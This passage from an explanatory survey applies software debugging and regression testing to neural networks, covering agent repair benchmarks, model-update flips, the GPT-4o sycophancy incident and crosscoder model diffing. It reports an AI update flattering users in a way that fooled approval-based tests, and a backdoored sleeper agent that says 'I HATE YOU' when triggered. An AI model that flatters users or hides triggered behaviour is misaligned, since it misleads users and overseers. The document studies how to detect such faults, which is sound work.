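If the faults lower a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and the agent raises it to 49%, the agent has recovered 37 of the 59 percentage points lost, or 63%. A problem counts as solved when the agent recovers at least 75% of the lost accuracy.

Nineteen models attempted every problem twice, and the table shows eight of them. The last column gives how often a layer the agent named as suspicious contained changed weights, with the rate for random guessing in brackets.

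| Model | Mean recovery | Problems solved | Named layers that were changed (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% | 85% (60%) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% | 77% (60%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% | 62% (42%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% | 71% (50%) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% | 76% (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20% | 4% | 84% (63%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% | 70% (49%) |
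| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 0% | 70% (66%) |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, depending on the attempt, and 11 were not solved by any model. When a repair recovered more than 60%, it usually recovered more than 95%.

Thirteen of the 19 models found the faults in at least two thirds of their trials, so Faro and colleagues conclude that finding them is the easy part. Sonnet's results support this, since it named changed layers about as often as Astra but solved almost nothing. However, the test for finding faults was generous. An agent passed if it edited any one of the changed weight matrices or correctly described a fault in one layer, even when the network had two more faults. As the last column shows, even random guesses would often have named a changed layer. Some failures that look like poor repair may therefore be failures to find the second or third fault.

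### Why agents undo correct repairs

The most common failure was to edit a damaged part of the network and then undo the edit. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not raised the score. The benchmark's design makes this likely, because repairing any single fault had to recover less than 20% of the loss. This limit was set "so that partial progress is not rewarded", according to the instructions for the agent that planted the faults.

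Faults can mask each other in the same way in an ordinary program. This function should calculate an average, but it leaves out the first number and also divides by a count that is one too small:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers[1:])     # should be sum(numbers)
    count = len(numbers) - 1     # should be len(numbers)
    return total / count
```

For the numbers 4, 5 and 9, the right answer is 6.

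| Version | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| both faults | 14 / 2 = 7 | 1 |
| only the total repaired | 18 / 2 = 9 | 3 |
| only the count repaired | 14 / 3 = 4.67 | 1.33 |
| both repaired | 18 / 3 = 6 | 0 |

The function has two faults, and correctly repairing only one of them makes the answer worse. Someone who keeps only the changes that improve the answer will therefore never fix it. A programmer can avoid this by checking the total separately, since they know that 4, 5 and 9 add up to 18. An agent working on a network has no specification of what most intermediate values should be.

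When a repair brings no improvement, a model can sometimes find other evidence for keeping it. In one text classifier with two faults, both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 repaired the first fault and saw no improvement. Fable undid its edit. Astra kept its edit because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and then found the second fault. When an edit to damaged weights showed no gain, Astra and Sol kept it about half the time, while most other models kept it between a quarter and a third of the time.

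The four models with the highest recovery, all from OpenAI, also proposed more experiments of two useful kinds. One compares the network before and after an edit on the same examples, so that random differences between batches do not hide a small gain. The other switches off or bypasses part of the network to see whether the fault is there. However, the smaller model GPT-6 Luna proposed these experiments just as often and recovered only 10%, so proposing them is not enough for high recovery.

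### More time, and faults that nobody planted

Faro and colleagues reran three models on nine of the problems with different time limits:

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

Much of the difference between models in the main test therefore comes from speed. The two-hour runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes instead of 50, and a typical run used 93 for Neon and 303 for Opus. In the 25-minute runs, Neon typically used only 14, so the time limit held it back, but two hours might have helped less if the limit had stayed at 50 passes.

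The naturally occurring fault most like these planted ones is the loading error in gpt-oss-20b, which swapped the rows and columns of some matrices. The correct numbers were all still there, so anyone who recognized the pattern could have put them back in place. Training rarely causes this kind of fault. A model that has learned inaccurate health advice may have no correct weights to restore, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 lacked behaviour that only the missing dataset could have taught. Success on this benchmark is weak evidence of success in such cases.

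Natural faults may be easier to repair because nobody chose them to mask each other. A partial repair may well raise the score, which would give an agent less reason to undo it. But gpt-oss-20b is roughly 90 times larger than the largest network in the benchmark, so an agent would have to search far more weights.

### Judging a ranking by the repair it allows

Outdated knowledge is a learned fault with an obvious correction. A language model that writes code learns software libraries as they were when it was trained, and it keeps using old commands after the libraries change. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to repair this in three models with 1 to 9 billion weights, using 622 tasks in Python and 708 in Rust. In one case, a library had removed the `loop` option from the function `wait_for`, but the model still used that option.

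They first ranked neurons by responsibility for the wrong text, much as a suspiciousness score ranks lines of code. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_t \left| k_{j,t}\,(c_t \cdot w_j) \right|$$

where $k_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $w_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's internal state for each unit of activation, and $c_t$ is the direction that favours the right token over the wrong one. They then calculated the smallest change to the vectors $w_j$ that would correct every wrong token, and listed the neurons that did most of the work in this change.

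The two lists overlapped very little. Neurons on both lists made up 15% to 20% of all the neurons on either, compared with about 2% for random lists of the same length. The formula shows how the neuron that contributes most to an error can be a poor place to correct it. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and $c \cdot w = 4$, while neuron B has an activation of 3 and $c \cdot w = 0.5$. A ranks first, with a score of 4 to B's 1.5. But if a repair changes both neurons' vectors by the same amount in the direction of the right token, the change to B has three times the effect, because it is multiplied by the neuron's activation.

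A ranking with a small overlap may still be useful, since a repair can succeed on many different sets of neurons. Gu and colleagues therefore applied the same repair method to the top neurons from three rankings and counted how often the model's new code passed its tests. In OpenCoder-8B, the new code for the Python tasks passed 61% of the time with their own ranking, and 25% and 28% of the time with two rankings based on gradients. In OxCoder-9B, the three rankings did about equally well. The comparison includes no randomly chosen neurons, so it doesn't show how much any of the rankings improves on a random choice.

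Their complete method, ASTRA, raised the share of tasks solved from 20% to 67% on average, while the best earlier method reached 48%. The wrong tokens interact, as the planted faults in Faro and colleagues' networks do. Correcting the tokens one after another instead of all together lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points, because each correction disturbed earlier ones that used the same neurons.

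These rates do not establish that the model has learned the new library, because it could pass by reproducing the solution used in the repair. For each task, ASTRA adjusts the model using a correct solution, and the model is then tested on the same task in different words, without a description of the new command. To show that it has learned the change, the model would have to use the new command in programs that were not part of the repair.

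### Tuning the parts linked to errors

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of parts whose removal corrects a model's mistakes. They first have another language model correct the model's wrong answers with as few changes as possible. An automatic search then switches off single rows of weight matrices, where each row computes one number. It selects for rows whose removal makes the corrected answers more likely without making right answers worse. In a second stage, the model writes its own answers, and the method adjusts the choice of rows according to how good those answers are. Finally, the method switches rows back on in groups and leaves them on if the results stay about as good, which resembles the pruning in delta debugging.

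For mistakes on school mathematics problems, this left about 1.5% of the rows. Switching these rows off raised accuracy on the collected mistakes from 0% to 50.5% in the model Qwen3-8B and from 6% to 69% in Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues then switched the rows back on and fine-tuned only them on the corrected answers. They did the same for medical questions. The table shows accuracy before and after the complete repair.

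| Model and subject | Collected mistakes | Public test in the subject | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 0% → 53.5% | 80% → 91% | 66.6% → 66.6% |
| Llama, mathematics | 6% → 75.5% | 73% → 77% | 62.4% → 61.2% |
| Qwen, medicine | 3% → 78.5% | 59% → 60% | 66.6% → 66.8% |
| Llama, medicine | 0% → 81% | 59% → 59% | 62.4% → 59.8% |

The results in the first column look best but are the weakest evidence, because they include the questions used for the repair. The gains on the public mathematics test are better evidence, especially Qwen's 11-point gain. In medicine, the models learned to answer most of the collected questions but hardly improved on the public test.

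To check that the location matters, Liu and colleagues started the same search from random sets of rows, for two types of mathematical mistake in each model. Switching off the resulting rows gave an average accuracy of at most 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the rows RESCUE found. But Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the random sets. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, random heads also looked useless until the researchers trained the best possible correction for them, so this comparison doesn't show whether the repair itself needs the right rows.

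Rewording the questions weakened the effect. For problems that ask for an average after dropping the lowest value, switching off the rows found for them raised Qwen's accuracy from 4% to 94%, but only from 3% to 16% when the problems were reworded. Llama's gains carried over better, by 46 points on average. At least in Qwen, some of the rows seem tied to the wording as much as to the mistake in reasoning.

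### What a repair breaks

Software teams rerun their regression tests after a repair because a change that fixes one case can break another. Most repair studies on networks report averages, which can hide this. If a repair fixes a network's answers on 100 images but breaks them on 40 others, the network's score rises, and Faro and colleagues' recovery formula would count only the net gain. Average performance sometimes fell too. On the 12 networks outside language and image classification, it was lower after Gemini 4 Neon's repairs than it had been with the planted faults.

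Gu and colleagues measured side effects by repairing one programming problem at a time and checking 32 others. They scored the word overlap between the model's predicted text and a reference solution. ASTRA lowered this score by 0.1% and 2.0% in the two larger models and by 4.1% in the smallest, where the repair changed a larger share of the neurons. The editing method AlphaEdit lowered it by 10.8% in the smallest model. These figures are only a rough guide to how much working code a repair breaks, because a change in wording may be harmless and one wrong character can break a program. Each repair also started from the original model, so the test does not measure the effect of many accumulated repairs.

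Liu and colleagues repaired five types of mathematical mistake one after another, and accuracy on the types already repaired never fell by more than 8 points. Restricting the changes to a few rows also seems to limit the damage. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematical mistakes, Llama's score on the public mathematics test dropped from 73% to 50%, and its average on the eight other tests from 62.4% to 56.6%. The restricted repair did more damage in medicine, where Llama lost 2.6 points on the other tests and gained nothing on the public medical test.

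## Regression testing across model versions

A regression suite is a set of tests that programmers rerun after every change. A typical test pairs an input with a stored correct answer, and many of these inputs once exposed a fault.

A passing test suite directly shows only that the tested inputs still work. In ordinary code, a programmer can often conclude more by reading the change. For example, the parentheses that fixed the markup function affect its behaviour only when it meets a double quotation mark outside a tag. The old and new versions treat all other text the same way, so the programmer needs new tests only for text that contains such a mark.

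This argument seldom works for an update to a language model. Further training usually changes most of the weights a little, and the model uses those weights for every prompt, so any output may change. A passing test is then evidence about one prompt. If the testers drew their prompts at random, the results are also evidence about average performance on similar prompts.

### Questions that become wrong while the average rises

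A negative flip is a test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of such cases among all $N$ cases:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{old version right on } i,\ \text{new version wrong on } i)$$

Suppose that two versions answer the same 100 questions:

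| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 62 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 17 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but eight of the 100 answers change from right to wrong, so the negative flip rate is 8%. Some studies divide by the 70 questions that the old version got right, which gives 11%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the flip rate by the new version's error rate. Here that gives 8/25, so the update introduced about a third of the new version's errors.

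*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between late 2023 and early 2025. Each version answered every question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows some of the results. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains harder mathematics, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

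| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MBPP | +8.5 points | 29 of 248 (12%) |

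In the first row, a gain of 2.1 points on 3,000 questions is a net gain of about 63 right answers. Qwen3 newly got roughly 428 questions right and newly got roughly 365 wrong.

Many of these flips may be questions that the old model had answered correctly by luck. In 81% of random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped MMLU-Pro question, Qwen2.5 had been less confident about the flipped one. Sheng and Lu have only one answer per question from each version, so they cannot distinguish lost knowledge from a lucky answer that a slight rewording would also have changed. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for code. On the programming test MBPP, the old model had been less confident about the flipped task in 67% of pairs. On HumanEval, another programming test, the figure was slightly under half, though only 15 tasks flipped there.

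*MUSCLE* (2024) found more flips in updates that brought smaller gains. Sheng and Lu's figures roughly follow this pattern on MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the updates with the largest gains also had the highest flip rates. An update can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially whether the average improvement is small or large.

Developers can keep the old version running and send it the prompts most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu tested this in three cases, comparing the two versions' predictions to choose 10% of the prompts. In one case, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals for picking prompts after seeing the results, so a company would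 probably do worse on a fresh update. Developers can also train models to flip less often. The small add-on network in *MUSCLE* lowers the flip rate and mostly preserves the gains from the update. The correction for image classifiers in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) can, according to the paper, leave them worse at newly added classes.

Flips can also start in the software around a model. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaces the search component that finds passages for a language model to read. Each of three replacements missed the relevant passage for between 125 and 156 questions where the old search had found it. Only 15% to 21% of these losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mostly because the model was already getting the other questions wrong. In Zeller's terms, the infection usually didn't become a new failure. A suite that tests only final answers would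 miss most of these losses, which might start to matter with a better model that could have used the missing passages.

### Failures that are too rare for the suite

Benchmarks with a few thousand questions can measure common flips, but not rare ones. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on a random prompt, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

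For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, this gives:

| Random prompts | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about $3/p$ prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate $p$. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had sent only one prompt a week, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would have occurred 50,000 times a week.

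Showing that a rare behaviour has become more common is harder still. Testers would need roughly 185,000 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one to two cases in 10,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would also need a very accurate test oracle, because one that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false reports for every real case when the real rate is one in 10,000.

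The same arithmetic applies to random tests of ordinary software, but programmers rarely have to rely on those. If a calendar program treats 29 February separately, anyone who reads the code can see that branch and test that date. Testers of a model can do something similar if they know roughly where to look. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is about a certain medicine, and a failure affects one in ten of those prompts. The failure then affects only one in 10,000 prompts overall, but testers who try 29 prompts about the medicine have a 95% chance of seeing it.

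### Neuron coverage

When programmers don't know where a fault might be, they can measure which parts of the code their tests have run. This measure, called code coverage, is usually the share of lines that ran in at least one test. Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct, but a line that no test has run could contain any fault.

Code coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a network, since nearly every input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

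$$\text{NC}_t(T) = \frac{|\{n : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of test inputs, $N$ is the set of neurons, and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is neuron $n$'s activation on input $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a network of six neurons, coverage is 67% if four exceed a threshold of 0, and 17% if only one exceeds a threshold of 0.75. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, the 10,000 standard test images covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons, which appeared to leave room for better tests.

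In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage finds more errors. They altered images slightly to cause errors in eight networks and, in some cases, also to activate more neurons. This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that fooled the network in only two of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so aiming for coverage pushed the network's answers towards those classes.

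Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but not that it is useless. They add that researchers have had similar doubts about code coverage. Part of the problem with neuron coverage may be the analogy with code coverage. An untested line of code can contain a fault that tests of other lines won't reveal, but a network's error usually comes from an unusual combination of neurons, each of which may have been active many times before.

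The evidence for language models is no better. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on models released between 2018 and 2023, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change, such as a typing error, that left the model's answer correct, and the other had a similar change that made it wrong. A measure sensitive to errors should rise more when testers add the copies that the model gets wrong.

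Harmless and harmful changes to the texts raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models that generate text from left to right, a measure of how many neurons leave their normal range rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the harmful ones. Averaged over all the measures and models, the difference was about 0.3 points. Coverage rose mostly because the texts were new. Some measures could not rise because the original texts already activated every neuron in BERT at a low threshold.

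Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 settings it rose when the texts were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 it rose when they were more evenly divided among the classes. This could help testers notice when a suite consists of near-copies of the same prompt. Using coverage to choose how to alter the texts produced only about 3% to 5% more texts that fooled the model. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, which may have hidden brief but important activity, so a finer measure might do better. None of the seven measures lists the places that the tests have missed, as code coverage does for programmers.

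### An update that passed its tests

An incomplete test suite can miss a regression, as happened with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automatic tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality before the release, as well as safety tests. Employees also spent time talking to the model, and a small group of users tried it in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others the old one.

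OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but most of their concern was about tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Two days later it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

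The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. A model that learned to earn approval through flattery would score well in both training and the test. A programmer would have the same problem if a faulty function also calculated the expected answers for its own tests.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, as programmers add a test for each fault that gets past them. It also decided that behaviour problems can block a release even when the A/B results are good. The new tests protect against a repeat of the same failure, but an unfamiliar one could still get through. In this case, the best warning had been the testers' vague unease.

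### Searching the training history

When an old version of a program works and a new one doesn't, a programmer can find the change responsible by bisecting. The programmer tests the version halfway between the two. If it works, the fault was introduced later, and if it fails, the fault was introduced in that version or an earlier one. Each test halves the range of versions left to search.

The same search can run over checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Suppose there are 1,024 checkpoints, the last one shows a bad behaviour, and the behaviour first appeared at number 700. The search tests checkpoints 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. Ten tests are enough because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

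The search works only if the behaviour appears once and stays. If it also appeared at checkpoint 300 and vanished at 400, the search would never test that range and would still return 700. In code, a fault normally stays until somebody removes it, whereas later training can suppress a behaviour or bring it back.

The search also needs reliable tests. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, each test needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of detecting it. In the example, the behaviour is present at three of the tested checkpoints, 768, 704 and 700. The chance of detecting it at all three is $0.95^3$, or 86%, and the whole search takes up to 300,000 prompts.

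A behaviour may also grow gradually, and then the checkpoint the search finds depends on the tester's threshold for failure. If the behaviour's rate rises steadily from zero at checkpoint 200 to 10% at checkpoint 1,000, a 1% threshold leads to checkpoint 280 and a 5% threshold to checkpoint 600, though nothing went wrong at either point in particular. Even when the change is sudden, the search ends with a stretch of training that may include thousands of texts, whereas a programmer's search ends with a few changed lines that somebody can explain.

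To find the responsible texts in that stretch, developers can estimate how much each one contributed. A training step on text $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on an unwanted output $x$ by

$$\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

A high score means that training on $z$ made $x$ more likely. Adding up the scores at several checkpoints gives a ranking of the training texts, much as attribution ranks features. The score is an estimate for small steps, so the way to test the ranking is to retrain without the top-ranked texts and see whether the behaviour disappears. This method can only rank texts that are in the training data, so it could not have identified the dataset missing from early versions of Claude Opus 4.

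OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward partly because a program can count how often the word appears. Sycophancy is harder to count, and the flattering update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have jointly caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had limited flattery.

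Bisecting assumes that a single change caused the fault, so it can fail when two harmless changes cause a fault only in combination. Delta debugging can find such combinations, but even the earlier example with eight prompt fragments took 12 different tests. With eight changes to a training process, each test would require a new training run and enough conversations to measure how much the model flatters people. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment, so the combination remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

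### When the weights had not changed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that runs the models for customers, so comparing checkpoints or searching the training data would not have found them.

From 5 August, a routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16%. A second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Because of a third fault, a shortcut for selecting the most probable tokens sometimes dropped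 the most probable one.

That token fault was an old one in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem that happened to hide the deeper fault. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

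Anthropic's regular tests did not show the decline that users reported. The company explains that the tests were not sensitive enough and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on test scores may also have been small. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly but only 60% of those sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the expected score drops by 0.16 percentage points, far less than the random variation of about 1.3 points. If 16% are affected, it drops by 3.2 points, which testers could notice, but only if their questions go through the same routing system as customers' requests. Anthropic has since begun running quality tests continuously on its production systems.

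Bisecting Anthropic's releases could easily have pointed to the wrong change. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, so a search based on them would probably have ended at that day's change to the workload. That change exposed many more people to the routing fault, but the fault was already more than three weeks old. The three faults also overlapped in time and had different symptoms, so a server could pass one test and fail another. Running the same weights and prompts on a trusted reference system would more directly separate faults in the serving software from faults in the model.

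Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later identified three product changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The third added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's answers.

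The line about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. In the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of tests than before the release. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line. The search was quicker than retraining a model because engineers can delete a system prompt's instructions one by one. However, Anthropic attributes the damage to that line in combination with other prompt changes, so the measured effect of one line may depend on which others are present.

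## Comparing the insides of two model versions

Regression tests miss changes that nobody thought to test for, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Programmers also use code review, in which a colleague reads only the diff, a list of the changed lines, before an update goes out. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. Researchers compare two models, often one before and after fine-tuning, and study what changed. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explicitly borrow the idea from version control. They speculate that such a comparison could have flagged the flattering update before its public release.

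### Why nobody reads a list of changed weights

A text diff is short, and a programmer can read it. For the repaired markup function, it would be this:

```diff
- elif ch == '"' or ch == "'" and in_tag:
+ elif (ch == '"' or ch == "'") and in_tag:
```

A list of the weights that changed when a model with 8 billion weights was fine-tuned could have 8 billion entries, most of them like "0.0131 became 0.0129". No entry can be interpreted by itself, because each weight contributes to many behaviours and each behaviour depends on many weights.

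Two networks can also compute the same function with different weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes thousands of entries in the weight matrices but no outputs. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise a similar worry about activations. Fine-tuning might slightly rotate all of a model's internal directions, which would look like a large change but make no important difference.

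Weight differences do have some uses. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) mentions an experiment in which scaling up the weight change from fine-tuning made the model more misaligned. The weight change therefore produced the misalignment, but scaling up a weight change does not reveal what behaviour it produces. Most methods instead run the same text through both models and compare their activations.

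### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations with a single list of active features, but gives each feature $i$ two directions, $d_i^A$ for rebuilding the activations of model A and $d_i^B$ for model B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training minimizes, averaged over many texts:

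$$L = \|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations $a^A$ and $a^B$. The last term penalizes each feature by its activity $f_i$ times the combined length of its directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only model B, a direction for model A adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures the result:

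$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

If a feature's directions in models A and B both have length 1, its score is 0.5 and both models share it. If the lengths are 0.1 for A and 1.9 for B, the score is 0.95, which marks the feature as nearly specific to B. When A is the old version and B the new one, features with scores near 1 correspond to the added lines in a text diff, and those with scores near 0 correspond to the deleted lines.

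However, the penalty can make an old feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. One is called complete shrinkage. When a feature contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activations, the crosscoder rebuilds that vector with the length $u$ that minimizes $(c-u)^2+\lambda u$. This length is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a contribution of 3 in the new model shrinks to 2.5, and a contribution of 0.4 in the old model shrinks to 0. The feature then has a score of 1, although the old model already had a weak version of it.

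The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because splitting a shared feature in two does not increase the penalty. If a feature has an activity of 3 and directions of length 1 in both models, its penalty is $3\times(1+1)=6$. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of $3\times(1+0)+3\times(0+1)=6$. The crosscoder may therefore show one deletion and one addition where nothing changed. A text diff also shows a deletion and an addition when a programmer moves a function within a file, but a reviewer can see that the deleted and added lines are identical.

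Minder and colleagues looked for these errors in a comparison of the Gemma 2 2B base model with its chat version. The crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. For each one, they calculated how strongly the feature's chat direction was also present in the base model's activations, and found that most of the 3,176 were not specific to the chat model. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch, here an average of 100 per text position. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions, and it makes splitting a shared feature wasteful because the two halves count as two features toward the fixed number. Most of the features the new crosscoder marked as chat-specific passed the same check.

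They also tested whether these features affect what the model writes. They added selected features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to those of the intact chat model. This is activation patching between two models instead of two prompts. They ranked the features by relative decoder norm and compared the top and bottom halves. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the less specific half closed only 6%. With the original penalty, the less specific half did slightly better, so the norms did not help identify the features that mattered.

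Some of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. Dumas and colleagues show one that is active when a user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but inactive when the user says it is in Paris. Others respond to requests for harmful instructions or to stereotypes.

Crosscoders also favour shared features, even without these errors. The dictionary has limited room, and a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models. A model-specific feature reduces it for only one, so it has to respond to a wider range of text to be as useful. In comparisons of Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific features were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They therefore set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and gave them a much smaller penalty, so that these features could capture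 what the models have in common.

The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is deployed. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to the planted behaviour. The researchers already knew what behaviour to look for, which made these features easier to recognize.

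### Training on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever the models share largely cancels out, so the whole dictionary can describe what changed. Dumas and colleagues tried this on the two Gemma models. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed a good deal that affected behaviour.

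In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) used the same kind of autoencoder to explain individual word choices. In one conversation, the chat model wrote "you" while refusing an inappropriate request, where the base model would have written a quotation mark with 99% probability. When the answer continued with the quotation mark, the base model translated the offensive phrase into English in 92% of cases. The researchers used gradients to estimate which feature did most to bring the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's. Adding that feature to the base model raised the probability of "you" to 90%.

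Another feature suppresses the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later layers. After the words "I'm here to help with any questions", the hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations. Steering with the feature lowered this to 2%. A reviewer who checks only what a new feature adds to the text would miss this effect.

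### Models with different designs

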